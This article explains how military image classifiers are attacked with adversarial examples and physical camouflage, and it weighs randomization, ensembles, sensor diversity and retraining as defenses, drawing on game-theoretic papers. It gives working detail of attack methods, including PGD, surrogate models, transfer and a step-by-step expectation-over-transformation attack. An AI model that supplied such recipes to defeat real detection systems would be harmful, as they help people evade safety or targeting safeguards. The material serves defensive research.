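# Randomization, ensembles, sensor diversity and retraining as defenses for military classifiers

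## What an adversary gains from a fixed classifier

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a radar return, to one of several classes. Armed forces use classifiers to sort more imagery than analysts can watch, and a few weapons now use them to choose targets. Anyone such a system threatens has reason to study it and look for inputs that make it fail. If the model stays the same for months, those inputs keep working. Randomization, ensembles of models, sensor diversity and periodic retraining are four ways to remove that advantage. Researchers have tested them mostly on civilian data.

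The term "attacker" can confuse newcomers because it means whoever attacks the classifier, which in war is often the side under fire. A truck crew that paints its vehicle to escape a drone is the attacker, and the engineers who trained the drone's software are the defenders.

### How a small change defeats a trained model

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL in June 2026 that a classifier learns from a very large number of labeled images to associate colors, patterns and textures with the labels. For Russian vehicles in Ukraine, the obvious cues would be forest-green paint and the letter Z.

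A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each color, so each image is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Training divides that space into regions, one for each class, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. Even a small change to an image changes its label if it moves the image across a boundary.

The simplest kind of model illustrates why a small change can be enough. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the image has 3,072 values and every weight has the same size, w. An attacker who shifts each value by a small amount ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, moves the total by 3,072εw, because all the shifts change the total in the same direction. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and moves the total by only about 55εw (55 is roughly the square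 root of 3,072). Neural networks are more complicated, but they have the same gap between random and deliberate changes, which also limits what ordinary testing can find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, while an opponent who searches for it may find it quickly.

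An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. The Russian trucks that appeared in bold stripes in mid-2026 are a crude military case. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images in the training set. A person still recognizes them as trucks at once. The experts RFE/RL interviewed explained what the stripes could do, but none cited a measured effect.

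Other attackers compute the pattern from the model itself. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Den Hollander et al., 2020) proposed hiding military aircraft under a patch designed this way to defeat a neural network that searches aerial photographs. Du and colleagues later printed patches of this kind and laid them on or near real objects. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), the patches cut the detector's objectness score, its confidence that a spot in the image holds any object, by 25% to 85%. At the lower end of that range, many objects would probably still score high enough for the detector to report them.

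### What the attacker knows, and how researchers keep score

Researchers limit how much the attacker may change an image so that they can compare results. They choose a distance measure D and a perturbation budget ε, and count an altered image x′ as an attack on the image x only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε. Under one common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε.

The usual way to search within that budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the model's error, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the error, moves any pixel that has passed the limit back within it, and repeats. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Carlini and colleagues point out that the true worst case usually can't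 be computed, so a weak attack makes a weak defense look strong.

PGD in this form requires the model's internals, so it suits a white-box adversary, who knows the model and its parameters. A black-box adversary sees only the model's outputs, or less, and commonly builds a surrogate, a stand-in model on which to prepare the attack. The review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) describes how Zhang and colleagues did this for vehicle camouflage. They trained one network to predict how a simulator would lay a given pattern on a vehicle and how the detector would then score the result. They then used the network to search for the pattern with the lowest predicted score.

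An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one the attacker developed it on. Transfer is common enough that keeping a model secret is a poor defense. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, describes a patch attack that carried over to other network designs and datasets, and from digital images to printed ones.

Security engineers therefore assume that the opponent knows how the system works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues apply it to classifiers and insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defense. They do so because, by 2019, other researchers had quickly shown that most proposed defenses rested on wrong or incomplete evaluations. A frequent cause was gradient masking, in which a defense hides the direction that PGD would follow but does not remove the adversarial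 examples. An attacker can often recover the direction by querying the model or by using a different measure of error.

### Preparation, rehearsal and reuse

A fixed classifier gives the same answer to the same input every time. ARI, an American AI policy group, argued in an April 2026 paper that when a system's outputs are a reproducible function of its inputs, a capable adversary can engineer inputs that produce the wrong output. A rival intelligence service, it added, has the means to study a military system until it finds them. Paul Scharre, an analyst quoted in the paper, calls this "behavioral hacking".

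A fixed classifier first gives the attacker time to search for a pattern that fools it before the engagement. The search can run for weeks on an ordinary computer, and the attacker can discard a thousand failed patterns before painting one truck.

The attacker can also rehearse on weapons it captures or recovers. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone with no operator link killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials said that its small commercial computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, carried no encryption. According to Meduza (2026), which relayed an investigation by The New York Times, their experts could view the terrain images the drone used to navigate and read in its code what kinds of targets it had been trained to attack. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* that investigators examined modules from intact test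 drones in the same way. Ukrainian analysts had earlier examined another intercepted Russian drone, the V2U. Bondar (2026), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, drew on their analysis to argue that Russia had probably already fielded a fully autonomous system.

Neither news report describes anyone running the recovered software against test images. But an engineer who can copy code from an unencrypted module can presumably also copy the trained network, and would then have white-box access to it. Zaporizhzhia's defenses now include plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off image recognition. Anyone who knows that the drones seek out propane tanks could think of this without the code, but a defender with the network could test each arrangement of sheeting before relying on it.

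An adversary gains more when many systems use the same classifier. If every drone in a fleet runs the same network, a paint scheme that defeats one is likely to defeat the rest under similar conditions, so the failures occur together. Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to four Russian weapon families, according to Tom's Hardware. Shared hardware makes it easy to share software, but does not prove that these weapons do.

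A human operator limits the damage in some cases. Most combat drones still have a remote pilot, whom markings are unlikely to fool, as The Economist noted in an article that Infobae published in Spanish as *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026). A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's military technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes a strike. But where software screens the imagery first, the pilot may never see the target. Den Hollander and colleagues argued for the patch on this basis, since the operator receives nothing about an aircraft that the automatic analysis misses.

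### Four defenses and two uses of randomness

With randomization, the defender randomly picks the model, or some noise or transformation of the image, when an input arrives. An ensemble uses several models and either combines their outputs every time (an averaging ensemble) or randomly picks one of them for each input (a randomized ensemble). Sensor diversity adds a different physical measurement, such as radar or infrared alongside an ordinary camera, so that paint alone may not fool the classifier. Retraining replaces the deployed model at intervals, in the hope that what the attacker has learned will no longer apply. Engineers call any scheme that keeps changing the deployed model or its settings a moving-target defense.

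Randomness can hide which option the defender uses, even from an attacker who knows every option and its odds, as with a mixed strategy in game theory. Carlini and colleagues accept the draw as a legitimate secret if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each input meets these conditions, but a single random quantity added to every output does not, because the attacker can compare expected and observed outputs and subtract the difference. By the same reasoning, random settings that the manufacturer loads once into a drone are a weak secret, at least for that drone, if an adversary can recover it intact.

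A defender can also average out randomness by classifying many noisy copies of one image and reporting the majority answer. The purpose is to make the decision steadier, so that small changes to the image are less likely to alter it. It hardly matters that the attacker doesn't know the noise added to any one copy.

A defender can use randomization to keep the attacker uncertain, by classifying from a single random draw, or to stabilize the answer, by taking a majority vote over many draws. Suppose a model must decide between "truck" and "no truck", and it answers correctly in 70% of draws on a certain image of a truck. A single draw is wrong 30% of the time, while a majority vote over a thousand draws is almost always right. If an attacker alters the image until only 45% of draws are correct, a single draw still finds the truck nearly half the time, but the majority vote almost always misses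 it. Averaging therefore gives the attacker a stable target again, and it helps only to the extent that pushing the share of correct draws below half is difficult. Using a single draw keeps the attacker uncertain but causes errors on ordinary images too, and an attacker can still optimize one input against the average over many draws, which researchers call an expectation attack.

Whether any of these defenses helps in a given case depends largely on the answers to three questions.

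- Must the attacker commit before the draw? Paint dries days before a drone arrives, so a truck crew must. An opponent who can observe the draw and alter the input afterward faces a fixed model again.
- Can one input defeat every option? If a single pattern fools all the models in the pool, it makes no difference which of them the defender draws. Transfer makes this a live danger, especially among models that engineers trained on the same images.
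- How many tries does the attacker get, and what does a failed try cost? Someone probing an online service can try again for almost nothing, and a one-in-five chance per try becomes about nine in ten after ten independent tries. A truck crew whose camouflage fails may not get another.

### Small photographs and digital edits

Much of the research on these defenses uses CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 color photographs in ten classes, including airplane, ship, truck, frog and cat. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, which gives the 3,072 numbers in the example above. The collection is popular because researchers can train and attack many networks on it with little computation. A typical ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range for each pixel.

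Every CIFAR-10 picture belongs to one of the ten classes, but most of what a drone's camera records is not a target. Some targeting mistakes are also more serious than others. De Cubber told RFE/RL that designers who train an algorithm on military buses do not want it to generalize to school buses, so they cannot simply loosen the classifier until it catches every disguised vehicle.

The digital attack is also artificial because the experimenter edits pixel values directly, after the camera has captured the image. A truck crew can change only the truck, and distance, angle, light and weather then alter how it looks in the image. But the crew doesn't need to keep its changes small. Stripes far exceed any 3% limit, and it doesn't matter if a human observer notices them.

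Some of these differences favor the attacker and others the defender. Several teams that design physical camouflage report that digital patterns work less well outdoors. *VFACamou* (2026), on wearable patterns against drone cameras, attributes the loss to changing viewpoints. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) partly blames unrealistic training images, and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) raises a similar doubt about patterns learned in simulators with few vehicle models and scenes. Each paper offers its own method as the remedy, so each team has some reason to stress the failures of earlier work. Even so, laboratory success rates are poor predictors of how often a painted truck will escape detection.

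Carlini and colleagues describe the small-pixel-change setting as highly limited but defend its use. They argue that a model that resists such changes may still fail against realistic attacks, but a model that can't resist them will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. By that reasoning, there is little reason to use a defense in a weapon if it fails on CIFAR-10, and one that succeeds there still needs testing against paint, weather and a moving camera.

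## Switching among classifiers as a game

A mixed strategy is a choice among options by fixed probabilities. A goalkeeper who dives left with 60% probability and right with 40% is using one, and a penalty taker who has studied every match still doesn't know which way the next dive will go. A defender can do the same with classifiers by training several and choosing at random which one to use. *A Moving Target Defense against Adversarial Machine Learning* (Roy, Chhabra and colleagues, 2019) works out what the probabilities should be and how much accuracy they preserve. One of the four authors, Charles Kamhoua, worked at the US Army Research Laboratory.

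### Committing to the odds

In their game, the defender moves first and announces the probability of using each model. The attacker knows these probabilities but not which model will be drawn, and picks the most damaging attack. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. Announcing the probabilities follows Kerckhoffs' principle, since an attacker who probes the system for long enough can estimate them anyway.

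Moving first can even help, as *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, a 2008 paper on airport security by Pita, Jain and colleagues, illustrates with a small game. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at the same moment, the leader plays A, which gives the leader a higher payoff than B whatever the follower does. The follower answers with C, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits in advance to flipping a coin between A and B, the follower expects 0.5 from C and 1 from D. The follower therefore chooses D, and the leader averages 3.5.

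The defender gets no such bonus in the classifier game, because Roy and colleagues set the attacker's payoff at one minus the defender's accuracy. When interests are directly opposed like this, the defender's best switching probabilities are the same whether or not it announces them, so announcing them does no harm.

### The payoffs

Suppose the defender has several models, and model i classifies a share aᵢ of ordinary inputs correctly. The attacker has one best attack for each model. Roy and colleagues assume the worst case, in which each attack reduces its target's accuracy to zero.

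If the defender draws a different model from the one the attack was built for, the attack may still do harm through transfer. The paper measures this with a ratio, τ, which is the accuracy a model keeps under an attack built for another model, divided by its normal accuracy. At τ = 1 an attack does nothing to the models it wasn't built for, and at τ = 0 it reduces their accuracy to zero. The paper confusingly calls τ "transferability", although a high τ means that attacks transfer badly.

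Changing models also has a price, C, in the same units as accuracy. The defender pays it whenever the draw moves away from the model now in use, which is model 1. If πᵢ is the probability of drawing model i, and τ is the same for every pair of models, the defender's payoff when the attacker strikes model k is

U = τ(Σπᵢaᵢ − πₖaₖ) − C(1 − π₁)

The term in the first brackets is the average accuracy of the mix minus model k's contribution. The attacker removes the largest contribution, so if switching carries no penalty, the defender does best by making all the contributions equal, which means drawing each model i with probability proportional to 1/aᵢ.

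### Three models, with numbers

With three models of accuracy 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and no switching cost, the defender does best by choosing them with probabilities of about 0.29, 0.33 and 0.38, respectively. Each model then contributes about 0.26 to the average accuracy. The attacker removes one of these contributions, and the defender keeps 0.53τ.

| Defender's choice | τ = 1 | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
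| Always the 0.9 model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best mix of the 0.9 and 0.8 models | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Even draw among all three | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Best odds for all three | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

The optimal strategy gives the least accurate model the highest probability, because a more accurate model is a more attractive target and the defender has to use it less often to keep the attacker indifferent. Tuning the probabilities matters little here, since choosing each model equally often does almost as well. The value of τ matters far more. When attacks transfer well enough that other models keep only a fifth of their accuracy, the defender is right about one time in nine, even with the best probabilities.

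The mix is also less accurate when nobody is attacking, averaging 0.79 on ordinary images against 0.90 for the best single model. The payoff formula does not include this loss because it treats every input as an attack.

Adding models helps, with diminishing returns. With K models of equal accuracy a and free switching, the payoff is τa(K − 1)/K. At a = 0.8 and τ = 0.6, that gives 0.32 for three models and 0.43 for ten, and the payoff stays below 0.48 however many models are added. Roy and colleagues saw the same flattening when they simulated up to 100 models. A weak model may not be worth adding. Alongside models with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, a third raises the payoff only if its accuracy exceeds about 0.42.

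They also simulated attackers who overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, as people tend to. The defender usually did better against these attackers than against rational ones, by up to 25%. An attacker's mistake can't hurt a defender who has already set the probabilities of using each classifier, so planning for a perfectly rational attacker is the safe choice.

### When switching costs something

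For three models, Roy and colleagues solve the game in closed form:

- If C is at least τ times the accuracy of the best alternative, the defender should never switch.
- If one of the alternatives, say model 2, is so weak that 1/a₂ ≥ 1/a₁ + 1/a₃, the defender should drop it and mix the other two, with probabilities a₃/(a₁ + a₃) for model 1 and a₁/(a₁ + a₃) for model 3.
- If the current model is that weak and C is at most τ[a₂a₃/(a₂ + a₃) − a₁], the defender should abandon it and mix the other two in the same way.
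- Otherwise, the defender should use all three, with probabilities a₂a₃, a₁a₃ and a₁a₂, each divided by the sum of the three products. These are the 1/aᵢ weights again.

Transfer also affects this decision. In the example, with the 0.9 model in use and τ at 0.2, a switching cost of 0.16 is enough to make switching pointless.

In the example, the published rules prescribe mixing all three models up to C = 0.8τ, even though a two-model mix is better once C passes about 0.59τ. The three-way mix yields 0.53τ − 0.71C, while the best mix of the 0.9 and 0.8 models yields 0.42τ − 0.53C. Above about 0.75τ, the three-way mix yields less than never switching. The formulas are reliable when C is small, which is probably the case for software that already holds every model in memory.

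### Tests on real images

Roy and colleagues tested the scheme on MNIST, a public set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression model and a support vector machine, which both separate classes with flat boundaries, and a convolutional neural network. The three models reached accuracies of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.99, respectively. The researchers then made 100 adversarial images against each model, using a different attack for each model, and tested every image on the other two. They report that switching kept accuracy as high as 0.5, instead of 0, when the penalty for switching was small.

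The transfer table doesn't fit the paper's definition of τ. Under that definition, a model keeps no accuracy against the attack built for it, so the table's diagonal should be 0, but it is 1.0. The entries may instead be the share of attack images that fool each model. If so, the images built against the logistic regression model fool the support vector machine 93% of the time and the neural network 86% of the time. This one attack succeeds on almost every draw, and even the best odds give an accuracy of only about 0.12. Reading the entries as retained accuracy, or swapping rows and columns, gives values from about 0.1 to 0.35. None of these readings gives 0.5, so that result deserves little weight.

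Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) had already tested the same idea more fully in *MTDeep*. Their defender picks a network at random for each image. They weight ordinary and adversarial inputs by the probability that an input comes from an attacker. If that probability is zero, the defender always uses the most accurate network. As it rises, choosing at random among networks becomes worthwhile.

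On MNIST they used a convolutional network, a multilayer perceptron (a plainer network without convolutions) and a hierarchical recurrent network (which reads the image as a sequence). They attacked each with a one-step relative of PGD and a budget of 0.3, or 30% of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. These are the accuracies, in percent, that each network kept:

| Network drawn | Attack on convolutional | Attack on perceptron | Attack on recurrent |
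|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 12 | 48 | 75 |
| Perceptron | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| Recurrent | 36 | 24 | 10 |

The best probabilities for choosing among the three networks are 0.27, 0.06 and 0.67, which hold accuracy at only about 30% whichever attack the attacker picks. Choosing the networks with equal probability gives 24%, and using only the best network gives 12%. With networks this uneven, setting the probabilities carefully matters more than in the worked example.

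On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Sengupta and colleagues tested six well-known networks against universal perturbations, each a single pattern that fools one network on most images. Choosing a network at random with the best probabilities kept accuracy at 42% under attack, compared with about 20% for most of the single networks. By their figures, the mix would score about 92% on ordinary images, modestly below the best single network's 95.5%.

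The paper also tests a mix of MNIST networks trained on adversarial images. It reports an error rate of 24% for the mix, worse than the 20% of the best single network. But by the paper's figures, choosing each network with equal probability would give roughly 24%, and the best probabilities would give about 16%. One of the four attacks in that comparison ran on only 20 images, so the gap between 16% and 20% is too small to trust.

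### An input that beats every model

Both games limit the attacker to a fixed list of attacks prepared against individual models. Neither game covers an attacker who optimizes one input against all the models at once.

Suppose a pattern works moderately well on all three models in the worked example, leaving each with a share σ of its accuracy. The mix then scores 0.79σ, so the attacker prefers this pattern to any single-model attack when σ is below two-thirds of τ. If τ is 0.6, σ must be below 0.4. If the pattern fools all three models completely, the defender's score returns to 0 whatever the odds. The defender is therefore guaranteed 0.53τ only against the listed attacks.

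Vorobeychik and Li (2014) identified this problem five years earlier in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*. An attacker who knows the true labels and every model can look for an input that all the models misclassify, and such an input will succeed with probability 1. They set this case aside because they didn't know how hard such an input is to find. Researchers have since built attacks on several image models at once, proved that a mixture can still outperform any single image classifier under some conditions, and measured a lack of diversity among the models in a military test.

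### How different the models are

Vorobeychik and Li then studied an attacker who targets one of two classifiers. Let Δ be the share of ordinary inputs on which the classifiers disagree. The attack always works if the defender draws the targeted classifier, and otherwise works with probability 1 − Δ. If the defender draws classifier 1 with probability p, an attack on it succeeds with probability 1 − Δ + pΔ, and an attack on classifier 2 succeeds with probability 1 − pΔ. The defender minimizes the larger of these probabilities by setting p to one half, which gives the attacker a success rate of 1 − Δ/2.

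The defender therefore does best by choosing each classifier with equal probability, however accurate the classifiers are. Roy and colleagues' weights depend on accuracy because in their game a model that the attacker didn't target still makes its ordinary mistakes. Vorobeychik and Li assume that the attacker has picked an input the target gets wrong, so ordinary accuracy doesn't affect the best probabilities.

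Their result implies that randomizing between two classifiers helps less the more accurate they are on ordinary data, because accurate classifiers seldom disagree. If each is wrong on 5% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 10%, and the attacker succeeds at least 95% of the time.

But the calculation assumes that the models disagree on attack inputs only as often as on ordinary ones, and the MTDeep figures suggest that this can be too pessimistic. The convolutional and recurrent networks were 99.1% and 98.7% accurate, so they could disagree on at most 2.2% of ordinary digits. Yet the convolutional network was still 75% accurate under the attack on the recurrent one, while the recurrent network was only 36% accurate under the attack on the convolutional one. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is evidently a poor guide to how well attacks transfer between models, so a defender has to measure transfer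 by running attacks in both directions.

An attacker who can't study the models directly may try to copy them. Vorobeychik and Li show that if the defender can learn a classifier efficiently from examples, an attacker who observes enough of its decisions can learn it efficiently too. Switching randomly between two classifiers makes the copy less accurate, but only in proportion to the probability of choosing the less likely one. They tested this on Enron emails by training two spam filters on separate halves of the features and choosing between them with equal probability. The attacker's copy was noticeably worse when the defender had little training data. With more data, the two filters became more similar and the advantage shrank.

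They reach a different conclusion for indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker alters a broad class of inputs rather than one chosen input. Hiding which classifier is in use then helps little, and the defender should usually use the more accurate one. A paint scheme computed against a particular recognition network is a targeted attack, while netting hung over every vehicle, whatever software the enemy runs, is closer to an indiscriminate one.

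### Randomizing a threshold

The case for randomness is stronger when an attacker must give something up to evade detection. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies a defender who must tell attackers from ordinary users and is penalized for false alarms. The attacker chooses how to behave, earns a reward that depends on that behavior, and incurs a fixed penalty if detected.

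If a bank flags every transfer above $1,000, thieves will move $999. If it lowers the limit, they will move smaller amounts, and the bank will flag more honest customers. In most versions of this game no fixed limit is stable, and the defender, here the bank, has to choose the limit at random. Dritsoula and colleagues considered every possible classifier and proved that the defender loses nothing by using only thresholds on the attacker's reward.

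The defender should set the odds of using each classifier so that the attacker is indifferent between attacks. An attack with a higher reward must carry a higher chance of detection, and the increase in that chance should equal the extra reward divided by the attacker's loss if detected. If a thief loses $5,000 when caught, each extra $100 stolen should raise the chance of detection by two percentage points. The attacker should imitate normal users, but only within the range of behavior that brings the highest reward.

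Unlike the games above, this one allows an input that beats every classifier in the mix, since a thief can always steal less than the lowest limit. Randomizing works here because such a small theft brings in little money. Whether vehicle camouflage is similar depends on how much a pattern that beats every model hampers the crew. It might block the driver's view or require the truck to stay parked, but if it is just a different coat of paint, it hampers them hardly at all.

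The paper acknowledges that its model assumes attackers keep their reward even when caught, which it describes as reasonable for fake news but not for spam. Another acknowledged limit is that each side moves only once, at the same time as the other.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, relaxed several of these assumptions. Their defender doesn't know the attacker's goals, and the reward can depend on whether detection occurs. They still found equilibria only in mixed strategies. They distinguished problems like spam filtering, which exist only because attackers do, from problems like image recognition, which would exist anyway. Their proof covers the first kind, so it doesn't establish that a vehicle classifier must randomize.

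### Random patrols

Security forces used mixed strategies before researchers applied them to neural networks. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have too few officers to watch every road and terminal, and an attacker can observe a regular schedule and plan around it. In August 2007 they began a trial of ARMOR, a program that chooses the locations of vehicle checkpoints at random, and that November they began using it to assign dog patrols to terminals. ARMOR solves a Stackelberg game with several types of adversary and gives more valuable locations higher probabilities. Officers can override the schedule, and the program warns them if an override undermines those probabilities.

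Pita and colleagues used simulations to compare schedules drawn with ARMOR's odds against schedules drawn with equal odds. On one Friday, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule scored 1.37 in the model's units of reward, while six teams on an equal-odds schedule scored −1.47. Such a comparison can show that the program solves its own game well, but it does not test whether real attackers behave as the game assumes. At the airport, police reported that ARMOR had replaced a routine of alternating checkpoints, and they made several arrests at checkpoints it had scheduled, typically of people bringing weapons in by car. Pita and colleagues note that this was not a controlled experiment.

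The US Coast Guard began using a related system, PROTECT, to schedule patrols in the port of Boston in April 2011. The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* reports that New York followed in early 2012, and that the Coast Guard then decided to extend it to Los Angeles and Long Beach. *PROTECT* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) gives patrol counts from before and after the change in Boston. Before the change, boats went out much less on one day of the week than on others and visited the more valuable areas inconsistently. Both patterns disappeared afterward. A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists judged that deterrence had improved, and crews reported more illicit activity. But the same team had also given crews better guidance on how to patrol, so the evaluation can't isolate the effect of the random schedule.

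Some users doubted that the schedule was random. One noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. With 60 starts, each equally likely to fall in any of the 24 hours, about two hours should go unused, so the gap was not surprising. Shieh and colleagues had to write a briefing on probability for lay readers to settle the matter.

A truck crew must choose its paint before the defender randomly selects a classifier, just as a driver must choose a road before seeing where the checkpoint is. But the driver can take only one road, while one coat of paint can fool several models. Models that use physically different sensors are closer to separate roads than three networks trained on the same photographs.

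Police randomize patrols partly because they can't be everywhere, but a computer with room for three small networks can often run all three on every image and combine the answers. Random switching is worth using only if it beats combining the answers, and neither Roy and colleagues' work nor the MTDeep experiments included that comparison.

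## Random changes to the image, and the attack that averages over them

A computer with room for only one network can still randomize its defense by altering each image at random before the network classifies it. The attacker then doesn't know exactly which numbers the network will receive. Three papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, proposed versions of this idea. Other researchers broke two of these defenses within months and the third in 2020, after an earlier attempt failed.

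### Three defenses and what they claimed

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each 299-by-299-pixel photograph to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then placed it at random inside a 331-pixel square and filled the border with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each photograph. They tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all their networks classified correctly, and the networks still got 97% to 99% of them right with the random steps added. Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, scored 0% without the random steps and 96.9% with them under a strong multi-step attack computed on the version without them.

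They also tried an attacker who knows about the random steps and alters the image to defeat 21 fixed versions at once. The same multi-step attack cut Inception-v3's accuracy to 0.6% on those 21 versions, but the network still scored 62.9% on newly drawn ones. They wrote that an attack on all 12,528 versions would be stronger but "computationally impossible". Combining the random steps with adversarial training (training the network on attack images) earned second place among 107 entries in a 2017 contest, while adversarial training alone came 56th. The contest scored every entry on a common set of attacks, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attack tailored to random resizing.

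Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five ways of cleaning an image, three of them random. One takes 30 random crops, enlarges each and averages the network's predictions. Another discards random pixels and fills the gaps with the smoothest image that fits the rest. The third, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs, choosing each patch at random from the ten closest matches. Their best defense stopped 60% of attacks by an adversary who had the network but didn't know about the defense, and 90% of attacks by one who didn't have the network either. Kerckhoffs' principle requires assuming that the adversary knows about the defense, and neither figure covers that case.

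Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, randomized the network instead of the image. Their method randomly sets some of the network's internal values, called activations, to zero, mostly small ones, and scales up the rest to compensate. They presented this as a mixed strategy in a zero-sum game between the adversary and the model. But a mixed strategy protects the defender only if no single input fools every pruned version of the network, and random pruning doesn't ensure that.

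### What the random versions have in common

A simple linear model shows why these defenses looked strong. Suppose the model takes 3,072 pixel values as input, and each random version of it gives every pixel value a weight that is the sum of two parts. The first part has size 1 and keeps the same sign in every version. The second has size 10, and its sign changes at random from version to version.

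An attacker who studies a single version follows the larger part. Shifting every pixel by ε moves that version's total by about 30,720ε. The next version has different random signs, so the shifts mostly cancel and its total moves by only about 560ε, up or down. An attacker who follows the shared part instead moves every version's total by about 3,072ε, give or take 550ε, which is about a tenth of the first attacker's effect on the version they studied.

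The attacker can find the shared part by averaging, because the random part averages out toward zero. After 1,000 draws, the average has the correct sign for more than 99.9% of the pixels.

### The expectation attack, step by step

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had already worked out how to do this with real networks. They were trying to keep an attack effective while a camera moves around an object, and they called the method expectation over transformation (EOT). Let t be one random change drawn from a known distribution T, f the network, y the true label and L the network's error. The attacker looks for the altered image x′ that maximizes

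Eₜ[L(f(t(x′)), y)], subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where Eₜ means the average over draws of t. The direction that raises this average fastest is itself an average, which the attacker can estimate from k draws:

∇Eₜ[L(f(t(x′)), y)] = Eₜ[∇L(f(t(x′)), y)] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇L(f(tᵢ(x′)), y)

The attack then proceeds like PGD:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Draw k random changes from the defense's own distribution and apply each to the current image.
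3. For each of the k copies, compute the direction that raises the network's error, and average the k directions.
4. Take one PGD step in the average direction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh draws, often hundreds of times.
6. Test the result on new draws that the attack has not used.

The attacker needs to know the distribution of random changes, but not which one the defender will draw. A large number of possible draws doesn't protect the defender, because the error in the attacker's average depends on how much the individual directions differ and how many the attacker samples. Ten draws out of 12,528 versions can give a usable direction, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a country of 300 million as in a city of one million. Errors in one step also tend to cancel over later steps. Fresh draws at each step keep the image from fitting a fixed set of versions, as it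 did when Xie and colleagues attacked the same 21 at every step.

The defender can make the average harder to estimate by using random changes that affect the network in very different ways. That raises k and the attacker's computing time, but the attacker does the computation only once, before painting the truck.

### A turtle that a network labels a rifle

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make Inception-v3 label it a rifle. They computed the pattern over a distribution that covered rotation to any angle, changes in distance and lighting, camera noise, and errors in the printer's colors. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the network labeled the turtle a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and labeled it correctly twice. They also printed a baseball designed to be labeled an espresso. The network labeled it an espresso in 59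 of 100 photographs and a baseball in 10. It correctly labeled ordinary prints of both objects.

A wider range of changes generally requires a stronger pattern, and no pattern can work if the change replaces the image with noise. The test also covered only two printed objects and varied the simulated camera distance by just 20%, which is far from the conditions of a drone approaching a truck. But the result suggests why random resizing would add little protection against camouflage. A painted pattern already has to work despite the drone's motion, the weather and the light, and the defender's resizing, which enlarges the picture by at most 10%, is one more disturbance of the same kind.

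### How the 2018 defenses failed

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine ICLR 2018 papers that claimed resistance to a white-box attacker. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the team broke six of them completely and one partly. They called masking that follows inevitably from a defense's design "obfuscated gradients." It can happen because a step such as rounding has no usable gradient, because randomness makes the gradient from one draw misleading, or because a very long computation makes the gradient extremely small or extremely large.

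Guo and colleagues' defenses included steps without a usable gradient, so the attackers needed a second technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real transformation to compute the network's answer, but works out how to change the pixels as if the transformation had left the image unchanged. This usually works because a defense that cleans an image has to return something close to the original.

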